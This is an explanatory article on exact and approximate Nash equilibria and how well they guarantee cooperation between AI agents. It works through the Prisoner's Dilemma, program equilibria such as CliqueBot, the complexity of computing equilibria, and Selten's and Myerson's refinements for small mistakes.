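# Exact and approximate equilibria in the theory of cooperation between AI agents

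## What is the difference between an exact and an approximate equilibrium?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The participants, called players, may be people, firms, states or computer programs. An equilibrium is a combination of choices that gives no player a reason to change its own choice while the others keep theirs. The equilibrium is exact if no player could gain anything by such a change, and approximate if some player could gain, but only a little.

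The distinction matters for cooperation between AI agents because the theorems that guarantee cooperation assume exact conditions: agents always choose the best option, carry it out without error, and know the other agent's strategy or source code. At best, real agents approximately meet these conditions. Only some of the theorems still hold in that case, and identifying them requires a few definitions and one small game.

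### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor offers each of two prisoners a deal for confessing against the other. The usual payoffs are below, with the row player's first.

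| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 point for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defection is better by 2 points in the first case and 1 point in the second, so it strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it is better whatever the other player does. If both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 point each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

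Any four payoffs in the same order produce the same dilemma, but the calculations that follow depend on their actual sizes. The argument for defection requires each player to know only its own payoffs, so a player needs no view about the other's competence, motives or code.

### Exact equilibria

A pure strategy is a definite choice of action, such as "defect". A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to the pure strategies, such as "defect with probability 0.9, cooperate with probability 0.1", and its expected payoff is the average of their payoffs weighted by those probabilities. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff available against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own.

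The Nash equilibrium is named after the mathematician John Nash, who proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one, provided that players may mix. Some games have no equilibrium without mixing. If two players each show heads or tails, and one wins when the coins match while the other wins when they differ, the loser would always have won by showing the other side. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds.

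Nash also gave an equivalent test for equilibrium, which requires every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability to be a best response. A player that mixes in equilibrium is therefore indifferent between the actions it mixes. A dominated strategy is never a best response, so no equilibrium can involve one. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

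In a strict equilibrium, any player who changes strategy alone does worse. The equilibrium's margin is the smallest loss a player can incur by switching entirely to a different pure strategy. Only full switches count, because shifting a small amount of probability causes a proportionally small loss. Mutual defection is strict, with a margin of 1, because a player that switches to cooperation lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. An equilibrium in which players mix can never be strict, because a mixing player is indifferent between the strategies it mixes, as just described.

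A pure equilibrium can also fail to be strict, as one of Nash's examples shows. Two players each have two actions, and both receive 1 if both take the first action and 0 otherwise. Both taking the second action is a Nash equilibrium, but not a strict one, because a player that switches alone still gets 0. If there is any chance that the other player takes the first action, the first action is better. Nash labelled this equilibrium an example of instability.

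### Equilibria that hold only nearly

An ε-equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. When ε is zero, this is a Nash equilibrium. Because ε is in the same units as the payoffs, whether it is small depends on their range. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an ε-equilibrium for any ε of 2 or more, since each player could gain 2 by defecting. The payoffs run from 0 to 5, so a gain of 2 is too large for mutual cooperation to count as close to an equilibrium. Computer scientists usually rescale payoffs to run from 0 to 1 to make such comparisons easier, which turns the 2 into 0.4.

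The idea of an approximate equilibrium is nearly as old as that of an exact one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash commented on a draft of Flood and Dresher's report and described the human subjects as playing an "approximation" to an equilibrium strategy. Economists used the idea to model imperfect optimisation. In Roy Radner's *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980), firms compete over a finite number of periods and are satisfied to get close to their best responses.

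Another reason to study approximate equilibria is that exact ones can be hard to compute. Finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in a class whose members always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Researchers have therefore asked how small an ε a fast algorithm can guarantee, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. For years the best guarantee for two players was slightly above 1/3 of the payoff range. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.31.

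That is still a loose guarantee, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. Suppose a player cooperates with probability p and its opponent cooperates with probability q. Defecting earns the player 2 points more than cooperating if the opponent cooperates and 1 point more if the opponent defects, which averages to 1 + q. The player gives up this gain only when it cooperates, so its average shortfall is p(1 + q). A guarantee of 0.31 on the rescaled payoffs allows a shortfall of about 1.55 points on the original ones. Two players that each cooperated 84 per cent of the time would meet this guarantee, since 0.84 × 1.84 is just under 1.55, even though both players always defect in the only exact equilibrium.

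### The well-supported version

The well-supported ε-equilibrium is a stricter way to relax the exact definition. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) explains the difference by starting from two equivalent tests for an exact Nash equilibrium. Relaxing the first gives the ordinary ε-equilibrium, in which each player's strategy as a whole must come within ε of the best response. Relaxing the second gives the well-supported version, in which every action a player takes with positive probability must come within ε of the best. The two definitions are equivalent when ε is zero, but they differ when ε is positive, and the difference can be large.

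Suppose, as an illustration, that each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects with probability 0.99 and cooperates with probability 0.01. Against such an opponent:

- defecting pays 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04;
- cooperating pays 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.03;
- the mixture pays 0.99 × 1.04 + 0.01 × 0.03 = 1.0299.

The mixture earns 0.0101 less than the best response, so this is an ε-equilibrium with ε of about 0.01. But cooperation, which each player occasionally uses, earns 1.01 less than the best response, so the pair is well-supported only for an ε a hundred times larger. The ordinary test weights an action's shortfall by how often the player takes it, while the well-supported test counts the full shortfall of any action the player ever takes.

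As a result, a small change in strategies changes the ordinary ε only slightly, while the well-supported ε can jump, as *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) points out. Here, a shift of one percentage point away from pure defection raises the well-supported ε from 0 to 1.01.

Every well-supported ε-equilibrium is also an ordinary one with the same ε. According to *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013), an ordinary ε-equilibrium can be turned into a well-supported one by changing the strategies, but the error grows from ε to the order of √ε times the number of players. Because of the square root, making ε a hundred times smaller makes the well-supported guarantee only ten times better. Fast algorithms have also achieved weaker guarantees for well-supported equilibria than for ordinary ones. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate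 Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) lists well-supported guarantees of 2/3 for general two-player games, from 2010, and slightly above 1/2 for symmetric games, from 2014.

### When cooperation is itself an equilibrium

The standard way to make cooperation stable in a single round is to have players choose programs instead of actions. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other's source code and then chooses an action. A Nash equilibrium of this game is called a program equilibrium. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers a program that compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if they are the same, and defects otherwise. Later writers call this program CliqueBot.

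If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one of them submits anything else, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player that deviated gets 1 at most. So the deviation costs at least 2, and mutual CliqueBot is a strict equilibrium with a margin of 2, twice the margin of mutual defection in the original game. (Two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium. The construction makes cooperation possible without making it the only outcome.)

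Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest that program games could model AI agents whose source code is open to other agents, and even language models, with the prompts people write for them serving as the programs. They also call CliqueBot-style equilibria extremely fragile. If someone from another community writes a slightly different version of CliqueBot, the two versions defect against each other because their texts differ, even though both programmers wanted to cooperate and chose the same method. The wide margin does not prevent this, because it measures what a player loses by deviating, and here neither player is trying to deviate.

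### Four departures from exactness

The CliqueBot failure comes from one of several kinds of inexactness. Distinguishing them is useful because an equilibrium that is robust to one kind can fail under another.

An agent that optimises imperfectly, such as a trained policy or a reasoner with limited time, may settle on a strategy that is good but not the best, and ε measures the shortfall. The appropriate version of ε-equilibrium depends on the agent. The well-supported version fits an agent that cannot tell a payoff of 1.04 from one of 1.03 but never takes a plainly worse action. If the agent does well on average but occasionally takes a plainly worse action, only the ordinary version fits.

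An agent may also choose the right strategy but, with some small probability, play something other than what it intended. Game theorists call this a tremble and use it to test equilibria (trembling-hand perfection is the best-known such test). The natural measure of this error is its probability. In the record of play, a tremble can look just like poor optimisation. The players above who cooperated one time in a hundred could have chosen a suboptimal mixed strategy, or they could have chosen always to defect and occasionally trembled. The difference affects how the other players should behave, because a player that expects trembles can take them into account when it chooses its own strategy. An equilibrium without trembles may then no longer be an equilibrium.

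A third possibility is that the agents make no mistakes but the model has their payoffs slightly wrong, perhaps because each agent cares about something the modeller left out. The agents are then in an exact equilibrium of a slightly different game.

Finally, agents may see or model one another imperfectly. An agent may be wrong about the other's strategy, or have some information about the other's program but not its exact code. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, this doesn't change the prediction, since defection is best whatever the other player does. But it is the central problem for the cooperative equilibrium of the program game, because CliqueBot's decision to cooperate depends entirely on information about the other player's program.

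### How a guarantee responds to error

When one of these errors appears, a guarantee may weaken in proportion to it. For example, if two CliqueBots have matching texts and each one's final action flips independently with a small probability δ, each player's expected payoff is 3 − δ − δ². When δ is 0.01, the payoff is about 2.99 instead of 3. Ordinary ε-equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma behave similarly. The shortfall p(1 + q) cannot exceed ε, so no player cooperates with probability greater than ε, and the prediction of defection weakens gradually as ε rises. Some guarantees weaken gradually but faster than in proportion to the error, as with the square root in the conversion above.

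Other guarantees hold in full up to a threshold. Suppose that every payoff may be wrong by up to η. The true payoff from staying put can then be η lower than in the model, and the true payoff from deviating η higher, so the gap between them can shrink by 2η. A strict equilibrium therefore survives, with its strategies unchanged, any payoff error smaller than half its margin. This limit is 0.5 for mutual defection and 1 for a pair of CliqueBots. The well-supported version of ε also produces a threshold. Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma always yields a payoff at least 1 lower than defecting, so a well-supported equilibrium with ε below 1 includes no cooperation, whereas an ordinary one can include a small probability of cooperation for any positive ε.

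Other guarantees, called knife-edge results, fail at any positive error, however small. Nash's unstable equilibrium is one, since any chance of the better action breaks it. CliqueBot's guarantee of cooperation is another if the error is a difference between the two programs' texts. A single differing character reduces the payoff from 3 points each to 1 point each, and a complete rewrite reduces it no further.

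That conclusion depends on how one measures the error, though. Suppose the texts match unless a copying error occurs, which happens with probability δ. Each player's expected payoff is then 3(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 − 2δ, so a failure rate of one in a hundred lowers it by only 0.02 points. Since a flaw that destroys cooperation when measured in differing characters can have little effect when measured by how often the texts differ, anyone who claims that a cooperative equilibrium is robust needs to specify which error they mean and in what units. For two separately written CliqueBots, δ is 1 because their texts differ every time.

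## Is an approximate equilibrium close to an exact one?

Using an equilibrium to predict what agents will do requires that nearly optimal agents behave nearly as the equilibrium prescribes. In an ε-equilibrium, ε limits how much a player could gain by deviating, but does not limit how far the players' strategies are from those of any exact equilibrium. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, distinguish between being "almost" at equilibrium, as players in an ε-equilibrium are, and being "near" one.

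We can measure the distance between two strategy profiles by the largest difference in the probability that any player gives to any action. This distance is 0 if the profiles are identical, and 1 if some player always takes an action in one profile and never takes it in the other.

Strategies close enough to an exact equilibrium always form an ε-equilibrium. Expected payoffs are sums of payoffs weighted by products of probabilities, so a small change in the probabilities changes them only slightly, and a player who had nothing to gain by switching strategies before the change has little to gain after it. It is harder to determine when an ε-equilibrium is close to an exact one.

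### What happens as ε goes to zero

In a finite game, an ε-equilibrium can be written as a list of probabilities, each between 0 and 1. Any infinite sequence of such lists has a convergent subsequence, so a sequence of ε-equilibria in which ε shrinks towards 0 has one too. The limit of that subsequence is a valid set of strategies, because each player's probabilities still add up to 1.

Along the sequence, no player can gain more than ε by switching to any single action. Each of these gains varies continuously with the strategies, so at the limit it is at most 0. The limit is therefore an exact Nash equilibrium.

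It follows that for any finite game and any positive distance δ, there is a positive ε small enough that every ε-equilibrium lies within δ of an exact equilibrium. If there were no such ε, the game would have ε-equilibria, for smaller and smaller ε, that all stayed at least δ away from every exact equilibrium. But a subsequence of these would converge to an exact equilibrium, which is a contradiction.

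This is one case of a general principle. Anderson (1986), in *"Almost" implies "near"*, set up a formal language for stating that an object almost satisfies a property, and showed that any such object is near one that satisfies the property exactly. His examples include commuting matrices, fixed points and market equilibria.

The principle gives little help to someone who has a particular ε-equilibrium and wants to know how far it is from an exact one. The proof by contradiction shows that a suitable ε exists without producing one, and its value depends on the game. Etessami and Yannakakis use this dependence to reconcile Anderson's theorems with a remark by the economist Herbert Scarf, who called the step from almost-fixed points to true ones non-constructive. Anderson fixes one function and lets the error shrink, while Scarf had in mind algorithms that must work for every function.

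### A small gain and a large distance

A two-by-two game is enough to show the problem. As before, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 3.01, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row does better with Bottom whatever Column does, by 0.01 against Left and by 1 against Right. Column's best response to Bottom is Right, so the only exact equilibrium is (Bottom, Right), which pays each player 1. At (Top, Left), Row could gain 0.01 by switching and Column could gain nothing, so (Top, Left) is a 0.01-equilibrium. It pays three times as much as the exact equilibrium and is at distance 1 from it, the maximum possible. It is also a well-supported 0.01-equilibrium, because Top is within 0.01 of Row's best action.

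An agent that ignores hundredths of a point could play Top indefinitely, and Column would have every reason to keep playing Left.

At ε = 0.001, every approximate equilibrium is close to the exact one. Top gives Row at least 0.01 less than Bottom, so Row can play it with probability at most 0.1. Right is then better for Column by at least 0.6, which limits the probability of Left to about 0.0017. When Left is this unlikely, Top gives Row almost a full point less than Bottom, so the probability of Top can be no more than about 0.001. Dividing ε by ten has therefore reduced the largest possible distance from 1 to less than 0.002. But if the payoff of 3.01 were 3.0001 instead, (Top, Left) would also be a 0.001-equilibrium, so no single ε is small enough for every game with this structure.

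With three or more players, guaranteeing that an ε-equilibrium is close to an exact one can require an extremely small ε, even when the game has a very short description. Etessami and Yannakakis construct games with a unique equilibrium and an ε-equilibrium almost distance 1 from it, where ε is so small that writing it down takes exponentially more digits than describing the game.

In their games, the equilibrium probabilities encode the results of arithmetic. Squaring 1/2 ten times gives about 10⁻³⁰⁸, so a player's two actions can have equilibrium probabilities that differ by only about that much. In a four-player version, an extra player earns 1 for matching that player's action, and nobody else's payoff depends on the extra player's choice. In the exact equilibrium, the extra player always picks the likelier action. Always picking the other one would lower its expected payoff by only about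 10⁻³⁰⁸, but would put its strategy at distance 1 from the exact one.

In two-player games, for any desired distance from an exact equilibrium, there is a small enough ε whose number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the game. With more players, the ε needed for known guarantees tends to be too small to be usable. *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (2014) gives such a guarantee for a refinement of Nash equilibrium based on small mistakes. The distance is at most δ if ε is no larger than δ raised to the power 2^g, where g grows polynomially with the size of the game. If δ is 0.1 and g is only 10, this limit on ε is 10⁻¹⁰²⁴.

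Nash's existence proof illustrates the difficulty. Nash defined a function that shifts each player's probabilities towards actions that would increase its payoff. The exact equilibria are the points this function leaves in place, and the points it moves only slightly correspond to ε-equilibria. If the function always reduced the distance between two points to at most β times what it was, with β below 1, then a point it moved by r would lie within r/(1 − β) of the equilibrium. Nash's function does not have this property, and it can barely move a point that is far from any equilibrium.

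### What a margin guarantees

Strict equilibria allow usable bounds. Let m be the margin and M the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. Suppose a player assigns probability π to at least one other player departing from the equilibrium.

With probability 1 − π, everyone else plays as prescribed, and the player's prescribed action then beats any alternative by at least m. Otherwise, an alternative could be better by at most M. The prescribed action's expected advantage is therefore at least (1 − π)m − πM, which is nonnegative when π ≤ m/(m + M).

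Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma has a margin of 1 and a payoff range of 5, so the formula gives a bound of 1/6 on the departure probability. This bound is conservative because the formula uses the worst-case payoffs off the equilibrium path, whereas defection is dominant and so stays optimal at any departure probability. For a pair of CliqueBots, the margin is 2 and the bound is 2/7.

That figure is close to the true limit. Suppose the opponent submits CliqueBot with probability 1 − π, and otherwise a program that cooperates only with one particular always-defecting program. CliqueBot earns 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, while that always-defecting program earns 1 and 5. CliqueBot is the better choice unless π exceeds 1/3. No opponent can lower this limit, because CliqueBot defects against everything except its own copy and so never receives the payoff of 0 that the general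 formula allows for.

The probability π is the chance that at least one of the other players departs, so the bound is harder to meet in larger groups. If each of the others departs independently one time in a hundred, a game with a margin of 1 and a range of 5 stays within the limit of 1/6 only when there are at most 18 other players.

A second bound limits how often the player itself departs from the equilibrium. If the others play the equilibrium exactly, a player that departs with probability p loses at least pm on average, so a player within ε of optimal departs with probability at most ε/m. For ε = 0.01, this limit is 1 per cent for mutual defection and 0.5 per cent for a pair of CliqueBots.

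The two bounds can be combined when every player is only approximately optimal. If π is at most half of m/(m + M), the prescribed action keeps an advantage of at least m/2, and a player within ε of optimal departs with probability at most 2ε/m. In the game with Top and Left, the exact equilibrium (Bottom, Right) has a margin of 1, and the payoff range is 3.01. So if each player departs from it less than 12 per cent of the time in some 0.01-equilibrium, each departs at most 2 per cent of the time.

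This doesn't exclude (Top, Left), where both players always depart. A margin a hundred times larger than ε guarantees closeness only for strategies already near the strict equilibrium. Something else, such as a shared history or a common design, has to bring the agents there.

### Combining strategies from different equilibria

Agents built by different developers may each play a strategy from some equilibrium, but not from the same one. This does little harm in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, every finite game of this kind has a value v, which is the average payoff that Row can guarantee itself and that Column can prevent Row from exceeding.

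Suppose that Row takes its strategy x from an ε-equilibrium (x, y). Row's best response to y earns at least v, the value of the game, so x earns at least v − ε against y. Column can gain at most ε by abandoning y, so it can reduce Row's payoff by at most ε. Therefore x earns at least v − 2ε against any strategy Column plays. The same argument applies to Column. If the players take their strategies from two different ε-equilibria, each earns at most 2ε less than it would in an exact equilibrium.

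The gain from deviating can still be larger than 2ε. The following table gives Row's payoffs in units of ε, and Column receives the negative of each.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | −1 | −2 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 2 |

The value is 0, since Middle guarantees Row at least 0 and Left holds Row to at most 0. At both (Top, Left) and (Middle, Right), each player could gain 1 by switching, so both are ε-equilibria with ε = 1. Combining Row's strategy from the first with Column's from the second gives (Top, Right), where Row gets −2 but could get 2 by switching to Bottom. Row's payoff is 2ε below the value, but Row could gain 4ε. In general, 4ε is the most Row could gain after combining two ε-equilibria this way, because Row's payoff is at least v − 2ε, where v is the value, and Column's strategy never lets Row get more than v + 2ε. If each strategy guarantees its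 player a payoff within ε of the value, the combination is a 2ε-equilibrium. When the original equilibria are exact, ε is 0, so every combination is also an exact equilibrium.

Coordination games have no such protection. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left and both keeping right are exact equilibria, but the drivers collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. The mismatch between two versions of CliqueBot has the same structure, and either player could gain 2 by switching to the other's version. Making the agents better optimisers would not prevent the mismatch, because each version is already part of an exact equilibrium.

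### Why agents may have to settle for approximation

Agents could avoid some of these problems by computing an exact equilibrium, but computing one is PPAD-complete. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved this for games with several players in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), and Chen and Deng extended the result to two-player games.

Allowing a small error does not necessarily make finding an equilibrium easier. In *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007), Chen, Deng and Teng showed that no algorithm can find an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions per player in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm. According to *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games*, they also ruled out fast exact algorithms for games with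 randomly perturbed payoffs, under a similar assumption.

Lipton, Markakis and Mehta give a faster method for a fixed ε. Some ε-equilibrium exists in which each player mixes evenly over a short list of actions, with repeats allowed, whose length is of the order of log n/ε², so an algorithm can find one by trying all such lists. The number of steps is of the order of n raised to a multiple of log n/ε², which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. With 1,000 actions, and ignoring the constant and the factor 1/ε², that is about 10³⁰ steps.

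Aviad Rubinstein showed in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) that this method is close to the best possible if the hardest problems in PPAD take exponential time. Under that assumption, there is some fixed positive ε for which any algorithm needs time of roughly the same order. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) calls the evidence for the assumption far from clear, although researchers have proved exponential lower bounds for algorithms that can only query the input.

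Finding strategies close to an exact equilibrium can be harder still. With three or more players, every equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities, so a computer can at best print an approximation. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that approximating even one of an equilibrium's probabilities to within any constant error below 1/2 is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers exceeds a given whole number. Since the 1970s, nobody has been able to show that a computer can even check answers to this problem quickly.

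*The Complexity of Exact and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (Liu, 2026) contrasts exact and approximate equilibria in games where a player's payoff depends on its own action and on how many others choose each action, but not on who they are. For a fixed number of actions and a fixed ε, fast algorithms find an ε-equilibrium. But with just three actions, finding strategies within a specified distance of an exact equilibrium is as hard as approximating fixed points of arithmetic functions in general.

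Finding a cooperative equilibrium is harder still, because the agents need a particular kind of equilibrium, not just any. Even in two-player games, it is NP-hard to find the equilibrium with the highest payoff or to decide whether some equilibrium ever uses a given action.

These hardness results are about the worst case in large games. The Prisoner's Dilemma takes a few comparisons to solve, and two-player zero-sum games have fast exact algorithms. The program game has an enormous number of possible programs, but Tennenholtz could write down the CliqueBot equilibrium without searching through them. The hardness results matter most for agents that have to find an equilibrium in a large, unfamiliar game with no special structure.

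### Equilibria that survive small changes in the payoffs

Even an agent that computed an exact equilibrium would be using its own model of the game, whose payoffs may be slightly wrong. In finite games, a strict equilibrium remains an equilibrium if these errors are within the half-margin limit. The situation is different when players choose continuous quantities, such as a price or the parameters of a neural network.

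*Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that an arbitrarily small payoff change can destroy any equilibrium of a continuous game. This is possible because a change that alters payoffs only slightly can still have a steep slope, which is enough to shift a player's best choice.

A one-player example shows how their construction works. The player chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and receives x, so the best choice is 1. Subtracting 0.01 × exp(200(x − 1)) from the payoff changes it by at most 0.01 but moves the best choice to about 0.9965. At x = 1, the original payoff rises at a rate of 1 while the subtracted term rises at a rate of 2, so the player does better by choosing a slightly smaller x.

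The old choice is no longer an exact equilibrium, but the player could gain only about 0.0015 by switching. In general, if no payoff changes by more than η, an exact equilibrium of the old game is a 2η-equilibrium of the new one, though even a tiny change can stop it from being exact.

To find equilibria that do survive, Lotidis and colleagues measure a perturbation by how much it changes the slopes of the payoffs, with respect to each player's own choice, instead of their heights. They call an equilibrium strategically robust if the very same choices remain an equilibrium under every sufficiently small perturbation of this kind. (They work with local equilibria, from which no small deviation helps, because a continuous game may have no global one.)

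The exact condition is that payoffs fall at a rate of at least some positive m per unit of distance in every direction in which the players can move. A smooth payoff function cannot fall at a positive rate in both directions along a line, so the equilibrium must be at a corner of the set of possible choices, where no player can move both ways along any line. For example, if the player receives x, the choice x = 1 meets the condition because the payoff falls at a rate of 1 in the only available direction.

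When a payoff has a smooth peak, a slight change to the payoff can move the best choice. If the payoff is −(x − ½)², the best choice is x = ½, and adding a slight slope ηx moves it to ½ + η/2. The new optimum is close to the old one, so a forecaster who only needs an approximate prediction loses little, but the original choice is no longer exactly optimal.

Strict equilibria of finite games are strategically robust. A pure strategy is a corner of the set of mixed strategies, and moving probability away from it lowers the player's payoff by at least its margin over the next-best strategy for each unit of probability moved. Lotidis and colleagues also show that a broad family of learning algorithms with noisy feedback converges to strategically robust equilibria with high probability from nearby starting points.

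The shape of the payoff near an equilibrium also determines how far a player's choice can be from the best one for a given small ε. At the corner in the first example, a player within 0.01 of the best payoff must choose an x within 0.01 of the best x. At the smooth peak, x can be up to 0.1 away, because the payoff falls with the square of the distance.

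## Which equilibria survive small mistakes?

The standard way to test an equilibrium against trembles, a player's occasional unintended actions, comes from the economist Reinhard Selten. *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten, 1975) treats perfect rationality as the limit of slightly imperfect rationality.

### Selten's test

The test starts from a perturbed version of the game, in which each player has a small probability of a lapse. During a lapse, the player picks at random from all their actions, each with positive probability. Neither the probability of a lapse nor the random pick depends on what the player intended, and different players' lapses are independent.

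In an equilibrium of the perturbed game, each player's intended strategy is the best available given that everyone sometimes lapses. Every perturbed game has at least one such equilibrium. As the lapse probabilities shrink towards zero, some sequence of these equilibria converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Any equilibrium that is the limit of such a sequence is called trembling-hand perfect, or "perfect" for short.

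In Nash's example of instability, two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if they both choose A and 0 otherwise. Suppose that each player lapses with probability ε, and that a player who lapses picks A or B with equal probability. Against an opponent that intends B, choosing A gives an expected payoff of ε/2 and choosing B gives 0. A is therefore better however small ε is, so the equilibrium (B, B) is not perfect, which leaves (A, A) as the only perfect equilibrium.

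In this game A weakly dominates B, meaning that A is never worse than B and is sometimes better. van Damme's survey *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002) reports that in two-player games with a single simultaneous move, an equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player's strategy is weakly dominated. A weakly dominated strategy can't be part of a perfect equilibrium, because it does worse than the strategy that dominates it whenever the opponent plays every action with some probability. Conversely, an undominated strategy is always a best response to some mixture t that includes all the opponent's actions. If it is also a best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy, it remains one when a little of t is mixed into that strategy, and the added actions are the trembles that perfection requires.

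The equivalence fails with three players. Suppose that Players Two and Three each have a strictly dominant action, from which they occasionally slip. Player One can choose X, which gives her a payoff of 1 unless both of the others slip, or Y, which gives her 1 unless exactly one of them slips. Both actions give 0 otherwise. Y is undominated because it is better than X when both slip. When nobody slips, X and Y both give 1, so Player One choosing Y is part of an equilibrium. But if Players Two and Three each slip independently 1 per cent of the time, the expected payoff is 0.9999 from X and only 0.9802 from Y. X is still better when independent slips are rarer, so this equilibrium is not perfect even though no strategy in it is dominated.

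The result depends on the mistakes being independent. If Two and Three make mistakes together one time in a hundred and never separately, X gives an expected payoff of 0.99 and Y gives 1.

### Some trembles or all trembles

An equilibrium needs to survive only one sequence of shrinking trembles to be perfect. Suppose the players in Nash's example get a third action, C, which lowers the payoff of whoever chooses it by 3 points.

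| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −2, −3 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −3 |
| **C** | −3, −2 | −3, 0 | −3, −3 |

If the opponent intends B but slips to A with probability a and to C with probability c, the expected payoff is a − 2c from choosing A and 0 from choosing B. B is the best response as long as slips to C are at least half as common as slips to A. Equally likely slips to A and C meet this condition, so (B, B) is now perfect. (B, B) would not survive if slips to A were three times as common as slips to C.

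A strict equilibrium survives every sequence of shrinking trembles. Its strategies remain best replies as long as the other players depart from theirs less often than a limit set by its margin, and the trembles eventually fall below that limit. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is strict, so it survives. Perfection only removes equilibria, so it cannot make cooperation an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

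If an equilibrium had to survive all trembles, some games would have no solution. Suppose One can take a sure 2 points or play matching pennies against Two for at most 1. One only plays matching pennies by mistake, and Two's best action then depends on whether One's mistakes favour heads or tails, so no single strategy for Two is best against all of them. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens therefore looked for sets of equilibria. They defined a stable set as a smallest closed set of equilibria such that every slightly perturbed game has an equilibrium close to some member.

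### Costlier mistakes and proper equilibrium

Action C in the table is strictly dominated, so no rational player would choose it, yet adding it to the game made (B, B) perfect. *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* (Myerson, 1978) introduced proper equilibrium to deal with this problem.

In an ε-proper combination of strategies, every action has positive probability, and if one of a player's actions has a lower expected payoff than another, it is at most ε times as likely as the other. If ε is 0.01 and a player has three actions with different expected payoffs, the second-best action is at most a hundredth as likely as the best, and the worst is at most a ten-thousandth as likely as the best. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such combinations as ε goes to zero. Every finite game has one, and every proper equilibrium is also perfect.

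In the three-action game, a player whose opponent nearly always plays B loses about 3 points by slipping to C and almost nothing by slipping to A. Properness therefore requires slips to C to be far rarer than slips to A. With mistakes distributed this way, A is a better choice than B, so (B, B) is not proper.

The justification is that players take more care to avoid mistakes that would lower their payoff more. This is plausible for an agent that checks important decisions more carefully, but the definition uses only the order of the payoffs. An action that is worse by a thousandth of a point must become vanishingly rare relative to the better one, just like an action that is worse by 5 points. Faults in a program need not follow this pattern.

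### Mistakes in games with several moves

Selten was mainly concerned with games in which players take turns, where a Nash equilibrium can include absurd behaviour at positions that play never reaches. In van Damme's example, an entrant can stay out of a market, in which case it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 3. If it enters, the incumbent can fight, which gives both 0, or give way, which gives the entrant 3 and the incumbent 1. In one Nash equilibrium, the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight. But if the entrant sometimes enters by mistake, the incumbent gets 0 by fighting and 1 by giving way. The incumbent should therefore give way, and the entrant should enter.

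Selten used the extensive-form version of perfection for such games. In this version, players tremble separately at each decision, as though a different agent with the same payoffs made each one. A player must therefore allow for its own later mistakes as well as the other players'.

Another of van Damme's games shows the effect. Player One can hand a task to Player Two or keep it. If Two does the task correctly, One gets 1 and Two gets 2. If One does it correctly, each gets 1. If the task is botched, both get 0. Suppose One expects to botch the task 2 per cent of the time and expects Two to botch it 1 per cent of the time. Handing it over then gives One 0.99 on average and keeping it gives 0.98, so handing it over is optimal. It remains optimal for smaller trembles in the same proportion, so the equilibrium in which One hands over the task is extensive-form perfect.

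Yet the complete plan of keeping the task and doing it correctly weakly dominates handing it over, and always gives One a payoff of 1. In van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium, One keeps the task because each player allows for the others' future mistakes but assumes that it will make none itself.

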